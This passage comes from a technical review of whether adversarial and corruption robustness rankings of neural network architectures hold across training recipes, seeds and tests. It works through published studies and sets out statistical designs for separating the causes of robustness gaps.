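With either initialisation, the bound rises with width until $m = L^3/2$, which is 500 neurons for a ten-layer network, and then falls towards a constant. With He initialisation, depth increases the bound, but only through the first term, which vanishes in very wide networks. With LeCun initialisation, each extra layer divides the bound by about 1.4. Experiments on MNIST with networks of up to ten layers showed the same patterns. Whether depth raises or lowers the bound therefore depends on the initialisation, which is a training choice, as well as on the architecture.

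The apparent advantage of LeCun initialisation may partly reflect smaller outputs rather than greater robustness. Zhu and colleagues note that ReLU halves the signal's energy at each layer, and LeCun initialisation does not compensate. A deep network's outputs therefore shrink along with its sensitivity, at least at the start of training. Dividing every output by the same number makes a network less sensitive by this measure without changing its predictions.

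Outside lazy training, the analysis covers only two-layer networks with very small initial weights, early in training. In that setting, the bound on average sensitivity to random changes falls steadily as width increases. Vardi and colleagues found that width made no difference, but they studied the worst case after endless training, so the two results are compatible. The claim that wider networks are more robust can therefore be checked only if the training recipe and the robustness test are specified.

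### From two layers to ResNet-50 and DeiT-S

The conditions of these theorems are far from those of ImageNet training. A 224×224 colour image has $d = 150{,}528$ values. Even if all images were orthogonal, Vardi and colleagues' theorem would allow only about 50,000 training examples at this size, against ImageNet's 1.28 million, and real photographs are far from orthogonal. Frei and colleagues' theorem does not allow even one cluster at this size if the spread in each coordinate is 1, and it allows about 300 if the clusters are very tight, with a spread of $1/\sqrt{d}$.

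The theorem's conditions may be stricter than the effect requires. In Vardi and colleagues' experiments on inputs with up to 1,000 coordinates, a short common change still reversed the predictions for at least 92% of the training inputs, even with $d^{1.5}$ training inputs, many more than the theorem allows. But they raised the learning rate during training and continued until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$, which no ordinary training recipe does.

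The underlying result on gradient flow also assumes that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. ResNet-50 and DeiT-S both violate this assumption because they have shortcut connections. Frei and colleagues cite an extension to a broader family of networks, but their own theorems cover only two-layer networks without convolution, attention or normalisation.

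Even if these theorems extended to large networks, they would not by themselves explain a robustness gap between architectures, because they compare two networks of the same architecture, one that training finds and a more robust one that it misses. If convolutional networks and transformers had this bias to the same degree, it would not make either more robust than the other. A structural explanation based on implicit bias would have to show that the same training recipe takes one architecture closer to its robust solutions than the other, and none of these theorems shows this. They do show that a trained network can be fragile even when its architecture can compute a robust function.

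### Images that small networks fail to learn

Sometimes the limit may lie in the architecture's capacity, the range of functions it can represent. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) looked for CIFAR-10 training images that a network never learns to classify correctly under attack. They trained four convolutional architectures with six methods, using ten seeds for each combination. Two methods were PGD-based adversarial training and its variant TRADES. The other four were adversarial distillation with four different robust teachers, where the network learns from the teacher's predictions on attacked images. They tested every network at the epoch with its best robust accuracy. For four of the six methods, the table gives the number of images, out of 50,000, that all ten runs got wrong. The last column counts the images that all 60 networks of an architecture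 got wrong.

| Architecture | PGD training | TRADES | Teacher "Gowal" | Teacher "Chen" | All 60 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 13,898 | 12,261 | 13,357 | 11,926 | 8,979 |
| ResNet-18 | 8,360 | 10,217 | 8,047 | 10,464 | 5,217 |
| WRN-28-10 | 2,816 | 5,084 | 2,713 | 9,744 | 1,697 |
| WRN-34-10 | 2,608 | 4,511 | 2,579 | 9,682 | 1,559 |

The two WRNs are wide ResNets and much larger than the other networks. Their advantage is unlikely to come from particular seeds or from one method, because larger networks have fewer failures under all six methods. About 18% of the training images were too hard for every MobileNet-V2, but only 3% were too hard for every WRN-34-10. This is good evidence for a structural explanation across these methods, at least for fitting the training images.

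The training recipe still determines how much a larger network gains. From the smallest architecture to the largest, the number of failures falls by 81% with PGD training but by only 19% with the Chen teacher. The largest network fails on 9,682 images with that teacher and on 2,608 without it, so limited capacity cannot explain most of its failures with the teacher.

The experiment also does not prove that the smaller networks cannot represent a robust solution. These methods failed to find one in sixty attempts, but another method might succeed. The architectures differ in design as well as size. Lee and Chung support their account with a theorem about a two-layer network, but they assume that the network cannot use one of the robust features rather than deriving this from its size.

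According to their theorem, a network trained to fit such images memorises random details of them, which an attacker can exploit on other images. Consistent with this, ResNet-18's robust test accuracy fell late in adversarial training, and it fell further when Lee and Chung replaced more of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones. Distillation from a teacher with low confidence on the hard images largely prevented the decline. Across five distillation methods, students averaged 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with this kind of teacher and 40.7% with a confident one. The two teachers also differ in other ways, so confidence may not explain the whole ten-point difference.

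## Whether an ordering holds for other tests, tasks and training methods

The cause of a robustness difference between two architectures determines whether the same ordering will hold for other images, attacks or training methods. A run-dependent ordering should disappear when someone retrains the networks, and a recipe-dependent one may fail under a new recipe. A structural ordering should survive both changes within its stated range and fail only where its mechanism no longer affects robustness.

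Suppose a network resists noise better than others because its large patches average out independent errors in neighbouring pixels. Its advantage should extend to noisy photographs of other objects, but not necessarily to photographs with a colour cast, because averaging does not remove a shift that is the same for every pixel in a patch.

Retraining is the simplest of these checks, and the leading forecasting methods in Windmann and colleagues' benchmark passed it. Studies that change the training method or the test often compare dozens of networks, so they need a single number to measure how well two rankings agree.

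### Rank correlation

The usual number is Spearman's rank correlation. If $n$ models have no tied scores and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The table works through four models with invented accuracies.

| Model | Test 1 | Rank | Test 2 | Rank | $d^2$ |
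|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 1 | 47% | 2 | 1 |
| B | 58% | 2 | 49% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 55% | 3 | 40% | 3 | 0 |
| D | 41% | 4 | 30% | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. This is a high correlation, but an engineer who picked the winner of test 1 would have picked the wrong model for test 2. If C and D had swapped places instead of A and B, the correlation would still be 0.8, but the engineer would have picked the right model.

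The value also depends on which models are compared. Removing D, which is far behind on both tests, lowers it to 0.5. With only four models, two unrelated tests would give 0.8 or more in 4 of the 24 possible orders, or 17% of the time.

### Forty pretrained networks and three ways to fine-tune them

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (Heuillet et al., 2025) tested how well robustness orderings hold when the training method changes. It started from 40 pretrained backbones, which are checkpoints that receive a new final layer for each task. They have 5 to 90 million parameters, and 16 are convolutional, 18 use attention and 6 are hybrids of the two. Most were trained on labelled images in the ordinary way, but five had already been adversarially trained, which the paper calls robust pretraining.

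The team fine-tuned every backbone on six datasets of 1,020 to 6,922 training images: aircraft, cars, flowers, pets, everyday objects and satellite pictures. They used two losses. Classic adversarial training scores the network only on attacked images. TRADES scores it on the clean image $x$ and adds a penalty if the attacked image $x'$ changes the predicted probabilities:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L(f(x), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

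KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. $\beta$ was 1 throughout, and the training attack had ten steps and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255.

Heuillet and colleagues used three fine-tuning protocols: training all weights for 50 epochs, training all weights for 5 epochs, and linear probing, which trains only the final layer, for 50 epochs. They tuned the learning rates, weight decay and schedule separately for each of the 1,440 resulting combinations. They then measured accuracy on clean images, on images with common corruptions, and under AutoAttack with three measures of perturbation size.

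Each pairing of a backbone with a loss has 30 accuracies per protocol, one for each combination of dataset and test. The next table shows the pairing with the highest average accuracy under each protocol and its rank among all 80 pairings under the other two protocols.

| Backbone and loss | All weights, 50 epochs | All weights, 5 epochs | Final layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-22k, TRADES | **1st (66.0%)** | 6th | 9th |
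| ConvNeXt-T, robust pretraining, classic | 43rd | **1st (25.8%)** | 15th |
| DeiT-S, robust pretraining, classic | 39th | 22nd | **1st (30.4%)** |

A convolutional network ranks first under two protocols and a transformer ranks first under the third. The amount of fine-tuning explains the change in pretraining. Short or partial fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their pretrained values, so any robustness must come mainly from pretraining, but fifty epochs of adversarial training on all the weights can add robustness that the pretrained backbone lacked.

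Heuillet and colleagues also rank the pairings by Borda score, which adds up how many places each one finishes above last in the 30 comparisons. This can mislead when most networks do badly. Under linear probing, EfficientNet-B0 with TRADES comes 10th by Borda score but 77th by average accuracy, at 1.8%, which is the same as guessing on these datasets. It probably gives nearly every image the same label, so attacks cannot lower its score, and it ranks above better networks whose accuracy falls to zero under attack. Average accuracy is therefore the safer basis for comparing protocols.

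The following rank correlations, calculated from the published averages, compare each cheap protocol with 50 epochs of full fine-tuning.

| Cheap protocol | All 80 pairings | TRADES only | Classic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| All weights, 5 epochs | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.10 |

Heuillet and colleagues recommend linear probing, especially with TRADES, as a way to find promising designs with little compute. These figures partly support that recommendation. The best TRADES network under linear probing, the transformer EVA-02 Base, ranks 7th after full fine-tuning, with an average accuracy of 58.7%. But the best network overall under linear probing ranks only 39th after full fine-tuning. With the classic loss, a five-epoch trial gives almost no information about the final ranking.

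Rankings agreed more closely between tests than between protocols. After 50 epochs, the average rank correlation between two of the five tests on the same dataset was 0.80, ranging from 0.68 for pets to 0.85 for cars. Heuillet and colleagues averaged absolute values, so a strong reversal would count as agreement. Among the small networks, the average was only 0.61, so someone choosing between them has less reason to trust a ranking from a different test.

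### Architecture and loss

Convolutional networks had the best results on all six datasets after 50 epochs, but this reflects an advantage of ConvNeXt over the other backbones more than one of convolution over attention. With TRADES, the 11 ConvNeXt backbones averaged 56%, the 18 attention backbones 36%, and the five other convolutional backbones 27%. Those five have at most about 25 million parameters, so size explains some of their lower average.

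Heuillet and colleagues report that TRADES helps convolutional and hybrid networks and that the two losses are equivalent for attention networks, but their averages only partly support this.

| Kind of network | Classic | TRADES | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (16 backbones) | 39.4% | 46.7% | 7.3 points |
| Attention (18) | 28.7% | 36.0% | 7.3 points |
| Hybrid (6) | 32.9% | 48.3% | 15.4 points |

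Attention networks gain as much as convolutional ones. The Borda scores behind the claim also show similar average gains, about 220 points for convolutional networks and 210 for attention. Only the hybrids stand out, and there are just six of them.

The loss matters a lot for some pairs. The study includes ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, each with ordinary and robust pretraining. The table shows average accuracy after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning.

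| Pretraining | Loss | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | classic | 26.3% | 28.0% | DeiT-S by 1.7 |
| Ordinary | TRADES | 29.6% | 22.9% | ResNet-50 by 6.7 |
| Robust | classic | 39.3% | 37.2% | ResNet-50 by 2.1 |
| Robust | TRADES | 32.8% | 44.0% | DeiT-S by 11.2 |

Changing either the loss or the pretraining reverses the order every time. The two smaller gaps could easily be noise, since the paper reports no repeated runs, but the two larger gaps are also in opposite directions. The pretrained checkpoints also came from different groups that used different training recipes. No structural claim about which of these two networks is more robust after adversarial fine-tuning could be true for all four rows.

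Other orderings are more stable across losses. When both have ordinary ImageNet pretraining, ConvNeXt-T beats the similar-sized transformer Swin-T by 13 points with the classic loss and 19 with TRADES. The order reverses under linear probing, where Swin-T leads by about four and five points with the two losses.

An ordering can also change with scale. Among robustly pretrained networks fine-tuned with the classic loss, DeiT-S leads ConvNeXt-T by 37.2% to 35.4%, but at the next size up, ConvNeXt-B leads ViT-B by 45.9% to 25.8%. With both losses, the larger ConvNeXt is more robust than the smaller one, while the larger transformer is less robust than the smaller one.

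Tuning may contribute to this. Heuillet and colleagues gave each tuning search 140 minutes of computing time instead of a fixed number of trials, so slower networks got fewer trials. They argue that this is closer to the limits engineers work under, and acknowledge that some backbones are harder to tune in the time allowed. The limit cannot explain why large networks did best overall, because it puts them at a disadvantage. It could explain part of ViT-B's low score, although ConvNeXt-B is about the same size and did well.

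### Opposite results on corrupted images

The conclusion of *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) seems to contradict the recipe exchange. The team trained 49 architectures on ImageNet for 100 epochs with the same schedule, label smoothing and light augmentation (crops, flips and colour changes). The main exception was the optimiser, because SGD fails on transformers and MLP-Mixers. Those models used AdamW with a lower learning rate and stronger weight decay, while convolutional networks used SGD. An MLP-Mixer exchanges information between patches through ordinary layers instead of attention.

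Tang and colleagues tested models against adversarial attacks, natural noise such as ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A, and system noise, which is caused by small differences in how software decodes and resizes an image. Convolutional networks took the top five places on ImageNet-C and on system noise, while transformers took the top five under AutoAttack. Swin transformers behaved more like convolutional networks, and Swin-B came first on ImageNet-A. Tang and colleagues suggest that Swin's local windows and shrinking grid, both common in convolutional networks, may explain this.

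Bai and colleagues, by contrast, found DeiT-S more robust than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C with every training recipe they tried for ResNet-50. A difference in metric, training recipe or choice of models could explain the conflict.

The metric does not explain the conflict. Both papers describe their score as mean corruption error. Tang and colleagues subtract it from 100 and report 41.4 for ResNet-50, which implies an error of 58.6, close to Bai and colleagues' 57.9. Tang and colleagues therefore probably also did not divide by AlexNet's errors. Because the two teams almost agree about ResNet-50, the conflict must come from the transformers.

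The next table converts the scores to accuracy on ImageNet-C.

| Study | Training | ResNet-50 | Transformer | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | light augmentation | 41.4% | ViT-B/16, 30.0% | ResNet-50 by 11.4 |
| Tang and colleagues | ImageNet-21k pretraining added | 42.7% | ViT-B/16, 50.2% | ViT-B/16 by 7.5 |
| Bai and colleagues | DeiT-S recipe for both | 44.4% | DeiT-S, 52.0% | DeiT-S by 7.6 |

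Pretraining alone reverses the order in Tang and colleagues' experiments, adding 20 points to the transformer's score and about one to ResNet-50's. This is consistent with Bhojanapalli and colleagues' results. Other parts of the training recipe also help the transformer. Adding dropout raised ViT-B/16 from 30.0% to 40.5%. A full transformer recipe with strong augmentation raised it to 41.5%, level with the lightly trained ResNet-50.

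With light augmentation, which is close to the usual recipe for a ResNet, ViT-B/16 had an accuracy of only 66.7% on clean images, compared with 76.3% for ResNet-50. Bai and colleagues' two networks were almost equal on clean images. Lower clean accuracy does not explain all of ViT-B/16's deficit on ImageNet-C, because ViT-B/16 kept 45% of its clean accuracy there and ResNet-50 kept 54%.

The training recipe therefore explains much of the conflict. Tang and colleagues tested a case that the recipe exchange left out, a transformer trained much like a convolutional network and evaluated on corrupted images. Together, the studies suggest that the transformer's lead on corrupted images depends on strong augmentation or a large pretraining set. However, even with a full transformer recipe, ViT-B/16 scored about ten points below Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S, although it has about four times as many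 parameters. The difference in size or in the details of training and testing may explain this gap.

The optimiser has no consistent effect on robustness among convolutional networks. AdamW made ResNet-50 less robust to most kinds of noise but raised MobileNetV3's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 30.2% to 36.5%.

### Orderings that change with the attack

In Tang and colleagues' study, the transformers were more robust under attack, but only for some attacks and limits. At the smallest limits, 22.3% of the images that ViT-B/16 classified correctly were still classified correctly under every attack in the test set. At the middle limits, four times as large, only 0.06% were. Under PGD, DeiT was more robust than ResNeXt at a limit of 0.5/255 and less robust at 2/255. ViT was more robust than ResNet under AutoAttack but less robust under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step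 and moves every colour value by the full limit. The AutoAttack result deserves more weight because AutoAttack is the stronger test.

A larger network can also be more robust by one measure of attack size and less robust by another. From EfficientNet-B0 to B4, robustness to PGD rose under an $\ell_2$ limit and fell under an $\ell_\infty$ limit. Tang and colleagues suspect that the larger input images used by the bigger networks caused the fall.

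Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, show how much the choice of attack can change a ranking when the architecture is fixed. They trained a small fully connected network on 1,000 MNIST digits, with three seeds for each of several kinds of adversarial training. The table gives accuracy at the largest attack limit.

| Training attack | Tested with FGSM | Tested with $\ell_2$ attack | Tested with $\ell_\infty$ attack |
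|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 53.3% | 38.9% | 75.6% |
| $\ell_2$ | 48.5% | 49.9% | 75.8% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 19.2% | 24.8% | 74.1% |
| none | 3.8% | 9.2% | 51.4% |

The $\ell_\infty$ network ranks first, with 74.1%, when each network is tested only on the attack it trained on, but last, with 19.2%, when all three are tested on FGSM. It ranks first mostly because its own attack is an easier test. Both attacks have the same $\ell_\infty$ limit, but the one labelled $\ell_\infty$ makes the full change only to the pixel with the steepest gradient and smaller changes to the rest. On average, its changes were about a quarter as long as FGSM's in $\ell_2$ length. The order of the networks trained with FGSM and $\ell_2$ attacks also reverses between the first two columns, by margins larger than the variation between seeds.

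Ismalej and colleagues also propose measuring how far an attack moves an image's internal representation, relative to the typical distance between clean images. Averaged over the three attacks, the $\ell_\infty$ network's representations moved furthest, which agrees with its poor results under the two stronger attacks. They call such measures attack-agnostic, but measuring the distance still requires an attack. The experiment compares training methods, so it cannot show whether the ranking of architectures would change in the same way.

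### Language models with matched training

Recent comparisons of language-model architectures often control the training data more tightly than the image studies do. Most of them measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, so they can show whether an ordering holds across different kinds of text, but not whether it holds under corruption or attack.

Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, studied two models with seven billion parameters. Olmo 3 is a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid combines attention with recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of the text. The two have closely matched data, recipes and tokenisers, the software that splits text into words and word pieces called tokens. For each token $x_i$ and the text before it, the hybrid's advantage is

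$$\Delta_i = \log p_{\text{hybrid}}(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \log p_{\text{transformer}}(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

On average, the hybrid gave the correct word a probability about 3.9% higher than the transformer did for content words such as nouns and main verbs (an advantage of 0.038), and about 2.4% higher for function words such as "the" and "of" (0.024). Its advantage was smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones and almost disappeared inside long phrases that had already appeared in the text. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at keeping track of people and their attributes, and the transformer was better at predicting a closing bracket.

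The hybrid's lead shrinks where recurrence should help less, as a structural explanation would predict. Theory suggests that attention can look up earlier text directly, which is enough to continue a repeated phrase or close a bracket, while recurrent layers are better suited to tracking a changing situation. Repeated phrases are also easy for both models, which leaves little room for a gap, but the effect of repetition remained when Li and Merrill adjusted for difficulty and word frequency.

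Although the comparison separates the effect of architecture from that of data well, it is less good at ruling out chance, because it uses one released checkpoint of each kind. Li and Merrill give less weight to a similar pair from Nvidia, whose two models also differ in normalisation, position encoding, attention settings and activation functions.

The hybrid's lead over a pure transformer also appears in other studies. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) reports that hybrids of attention and Mamba predicted text better than models using only one of the two, given the same data budget. This held across several model sizes and proportions of the two layers. *DiffuMamba* (2025) found the same in diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It compared three versions with the same objective, masking process and noise schedule. At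 1.3 billion parameters, the hybrid did best overall on text collections ranging from news to medical abstracts, and pure Mamba came second. Besides having different mixing layers, the versions with Mamba had narrower MLP layers to keep the parameter counts close.

The ranking of pure Mamba and pure transformer models is less consistent across studies. *TF3-RO-50M* (2026) trained one of each, with about 50 million parameters, on the same synthetic Romanian stories, and the transformer performed slightly better. Matched training rules out the data as the cause of the gap within either study, but it does not explain why the studies disagree, because they differ in model size, language and training objective.

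Only one of these language-model papers addresses robustness directly, with a theorem. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) compares a one-layer Mamba model with a one-layer linear-attention transformer. Both learn a task from examples in the prompt, some of which contain outliers, and they differ only in Mamba's gate, which controls how much each example counts. The conditions under which Mamba provably generalises allow more outliers than the transformer's conditions, including cases where most of the examples contain them. But both sets of conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so the transformer might also generalise when its conditions are not met. Because the theorem assumes linear attention, it does not directly cover the softmax attention in DeiT-S or Olmo 3.

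## Experiments that separate the explanations

Even experiments that closely match training across architectures usually use a single recipe, so they cannot show whether the architectures would rank the same in robustness under another. To separate structural, recipe-dependent and run-dependent explanations, researchers need to vary the architecture, recipe and seed in one experiment. In this crossed design, they train every architecture with every recipe, using multiple seeds for each combination, and score all the checkpoints on the same tests. Two architectures, five recipes and two seeds require 20 training runs.

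### Decisions to make before training

Before seeing any results, researchers should write down the range of training recipes, the number of runs, the tests and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Otherwise they may keep the recipes and tests that favour one architecture, even without meaning to.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) followed such a plan in a study of memory, not robustness. Small trained agents searched a grid for a red ball while seeing only nearby cells. An agent with an LSTM, a recurrent component that stores information between steps, beat a memory-free network by 25 points. Reveron-Fonseca then added controls and scored all the agents on 64 new maps, which stayed sealed until the analysis was final. A memory-free network of the LSTM's size came within 3.3 points of the LSTM agent once it received the current time step as an input. Most of the apparent benefit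 of memory therefore came from knowing the time, which helps because each search ends after 32 steps and the reward shrinks as time passes. Reveron-Fonseca added some of the controls after an early look at the results and labels those as exploratory.

The choice of score also affects how many runs a study needs. Reveron-Fonseca estimates that about ten seeds per agent are enough to detect a 10-point gap in the final success rate. A yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task would need about a hundred seeds, because 76% of the variation in that verdict between runs came from randomness in the evaluation. A robustness study that only counts how many networks pass a threshold could lose precision in the same way.

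### Estimating the effects

The table shows invented robust accuracies, in percent, for two architectures trained with five recipes and two seeds.

| Recipe | P, two runs | Q, two runs | Q's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41, 43 | 47, 49 | +6 |
| 2 | 47, 51 | 50, 54 | +3 |
| 3 | 38, 40 | 46, 48 | +8 |
| 4 | 50, 52 | 49, 51 | −1 |
| 5 | 43, 47 | 48, 50 | +4 |

P averages 45.2% and Q averages 49.2%, so Q leads by 4 points. The architecture effects are +2 points for Q and −2 points for P.

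Two runs in the same cell differ only in their seed, so the difference between their results measures run noise. Half the squared difference estimates the variance. This estimate averages 3.8 over the ten pairs, which gives a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

The interaction shows up as variation in Q's lead between recipes, but run noise also makes the lead vary, so its contribution has to come off. With two architectures and $S$ seeds per cell, the estimated interaction variance is

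$$\hat\sigma_I^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_t\big(\hat G(t)\big) - \frac{\hat\sigma_\eta^2}{S}$$

where $\hat G(t)$ is the measured lead with recipe $t$ and $\hat\sigma_\eta^2$ is the run variance. The five leads have a variance of 11.5, so the interaction variance is 5.75 − 1.9 = 3.85, a standard deviation of 2.0 points.

The uncertainty in the 4-point lead depends on which recipes the claim covers. For these five recipes, only run noise matters, and the standard error is $\sqrt{2 \times 3.8/10} \approx 0.9$ points, which puts the lead more than four standard errors from zero. For the whole range from which the researchers drew the recipes, the standard error is $\sqrt{11.5/5} \approx 1.5$ points. With only five recipes, the 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 8.2 points, so the evidence that Q leads on average across the range is borderline.

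Statisticians describe this as the difference between fixed and random effects. In *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) explain that fixed effects cover conditions a study can observe exhaustively, while random effects treat the observed conditions as a sample from a larger population. They recommend mixed-effects models, which contain both kinds and can handle more complicated designs, including those with missing cells. *DECoVaC* (2019) uses such a model with separate random effects for seeds and training settings, and tests whether each matters.

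A single estimate of the variance between runs can hide differences between training recipes. Jordan trained some CIFAR-10 networks without data augmentation and others with only a fifth of the training data. Both groups averaged 87.5% accuracy, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as large without augmentation. Researchers should therefore publish the scores of individual runs as well as the pooled estimate.

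The test images are also a sample. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) accounts for this by repeatedly resampling the available seeds and test examples and measuring how much the result changes. It does not pair runs of different architectures by seed. Pairing by recipe makes sense, however, because a recipe that is easier for both architectures raises both scores.

### Checking the sign in every recipe

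A structural explanation requires Q to lead with every recipe in the range, not just on average. In the invented table, each lead has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Q's lead of 8 points with recipe 3 is clearly real, but P's lead of 1 point with recipe 4 could easily be noise. Training each architecture with recipe 4 on about 30 seeds would cut the standard error to 0.5 points and probably settle whether the ordering reverses.

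One clear reversal refutes the structural claim for that range, but agreement among a few recipes does not prove it. If a share $q$ of the recipes in the range reverse the ordering, the chance that none of $T$ randomly drawn recipes reverses it is $(1-q)^T$. When five recipes agree, the 95% upper confidence limit on $q$ is still 45%. Bringing that limit below 10% takes 29 recipes that all agree.

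Using the size of the leads as well as their direction gives a more precise estimate but requires an extra assumption about their distribution. If true leads in the example follow a normal distribution with a mean of 4 points and a standard deviation of 2.8, P would win with about 7% of recipes. Five recipes are too few to check that assumption.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) propose a related test. It measures how often one algorithm beats the other when both the data split and the seed vary, and they suggest requiring a win rate of at least 75%. In their simulations, this rule missed about 30% of meaningful improvements, whereas comparing averages against a typical published improvement missed about 90%. But the rule is too weak for a structural claim, because an algorithm can pass while losing a quarter of the comparisons.

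### Why more seeds cannot replace more recipes

Suppose researchers train each architecture with $T$ recipes and $S$ seeds per recipe. Q's average score is

$$\bar R_Q = \mu + A_Q + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t T_t + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t I_{Q,t} + \frac{1}{TS}\sum_{t,s}\eta_{Q,t,s}$$

P's average has the same form. Because both architectures use the same recipes, the recipe effects cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. The average of $T$ independent interactions has variance $\sigma_I^2/T$, and the average of $TS$ independent noise terms has variance $\sigma_\eta^2/(TS)$. Each architecture contributes both terms, so the variance of the difference is

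$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar R_Q - \bar R_P) = 2\left(\frac{\sigma_I^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_\eta^2}{TS}\right)$$

The next table applies this formula with standard deviations of 3 points for the interaction and 2 points for run noise.

| Recipes | Seeds per recipe | Runs per architecture | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 4.3 points |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 3.1 points |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 2.1 points |
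| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.6 points |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | 4.2 points |

Training five recipes with two seeds each takes the same number of runs as training one recipe with ten seeds, but halves the standard error. With one recipe, even unlimited seeds would barely reduce the standard error below its value at ten seeds, because the number of seeds, $S$, appears only in the second term.

Bouthillier and colleagues reach the same conclusion through correlation. Runs that share a recipe also share its interaction, so their scores are correlated, here at 9/13 (about 0.69). Ten such runs give only as much precision as 1.4 runs that each have their own recipe. In experiments on five tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues measured how precisely repeated runs estimate ordinary performance when they reuse the settings from one tuning search. Repeating training with new initial weights gave at most the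 precision of two independent repetitions, each with its own search. Also varying the data split, data order and other sources of randomness gave the precision of between 2 and 100 independent repetitions, depending on the task. For 100 repetitions, reusing the settings took 21 hours of computing, and repeating the search each time took 1,070.

Extra seeds can even make false conclusions more common. Suppose P and Q are equally robust on average over the range, but a researcher tests only one recipe and judges significance by run noise alone. With the standard deviations above, the researcher would find a significant difference at the 5% level in 28% of studies with one seed per architecture, 69% with ten and 90% with a hundred. Most of these differences would be real for the tested recipe but would not hold on average over the range.

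Psychologists have the same problem when all participants see the same few words or pictures. *Power contours* (2019) notes that the number of items limits a study's statistical power even with infinitely many participants. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) warns that if the analysis ignores differences between items, adding participants can push the false-positive rate towards 100%.

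Published results suggest that interactions are often larger than run noise. Wightman and colleagues trained nine networks of 20 to 29 million parameters with all three of their recipes. The clean accuracies of these networks imply an interaction standard deviation of about 0.9 points, or 0.4 without the one transformer. For ResNet-50, the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.1 points.

In the four comparisons of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, DeiT-S is more robust by an average of 1.0 point, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points between comparisons. The 95% interval for the average is about −11 to 13 points. Some of this spread is noise between runs, but we can't tell how much from single runs.

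Training with many seeds can measure a gap precisely without showing what causes it. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained three architectures 50 times on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 beat a small vision transformer by 1.00 point, with a 95% margin of error of 0.08. But Huang trained ResNet-18 with SGD and the transformer for longer with AdamW and strong augmentation, so the runs cannot show whether the gap comes from the architecture or the training recipe.

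### Defining the range of recipes

The variance formula assumes that researchers draw recipes from a defined range. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, show that the choice of range can change the result of a comparison. They trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with several optimisers. When they tuned only the learning rate, SGD beat Adam. When they also tuned another of Adam's settings, the optimisers performed about equally well. The first result was statistically significant, so a significance test would not have revealed the problem.

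Cooper and colleagues object to treating the choice of a search range as random, because researchers do not draw ranges from any distribution and would not know which distribution to use. This is a strong objection to applying the formula to whatever recipes are available. It is much weaker if researchers define the range themselves, although their conclusion then applies only to that range. For example, they could draw the learning rate and weight decay between stated limits and switch on each augmentation method with a probability of one half.

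*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* takes a more relaxed view, arguing that random effects require only that the researchers could have chosen other items, not that they sampled items fully at random. Applying this standard to training recipes is risky because engineers usually tune a published recipe for a particular architecture. Ten recipes tuned for ResNets could give a precise average that is biased against transformers.

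### Failed runs

Some training runs collapse, as ResNet-50 did when Bai and colleagues combined adversarial training with AdamW. An average that leaves out such runs measures only how robust an architecture is when training succeeds. Suppose all ten runs of P reach 45% robust accuracy, while six runs of Q reach 50% and four collapse to 0.1%. Q's average is 5 points higher than P's among successful runs but about 15 points lower across all runs. Researchers should report both averages and the failure rate. An engineer who can retrain after a failure may still prefer Q, which would need an average of 1.7 runs to produce a usable network.

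Failures also matter for the sign check. If Q always collapses with one recipe and P does not, Q loses with that recipe. Removing the recipe would leave only recipes that suit both architectures and make the ordering look more stable than it is. Mixed-effects models do not solve this problem, because they normally assume that whether a score is missing is unrelated to how low it would have been.

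The experimental plan should define what counts as a failed run, because the line between a poor run and a failed one is not always clear. When Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, the larger version's test accuracy varied by more than 15 points. The estimated standard deviation of real quality was 2.08 points for the larger version and 0.21 for the smaller one.

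Reveron-Fonseca's system never restarted failed runs automatically. In the first part of the study, a planned computer restart interrupted one run and a memory safeguard stopped another. Reveron-Fonseca repeated both with their original seeds and kept the partial results.

### Cheaper designs

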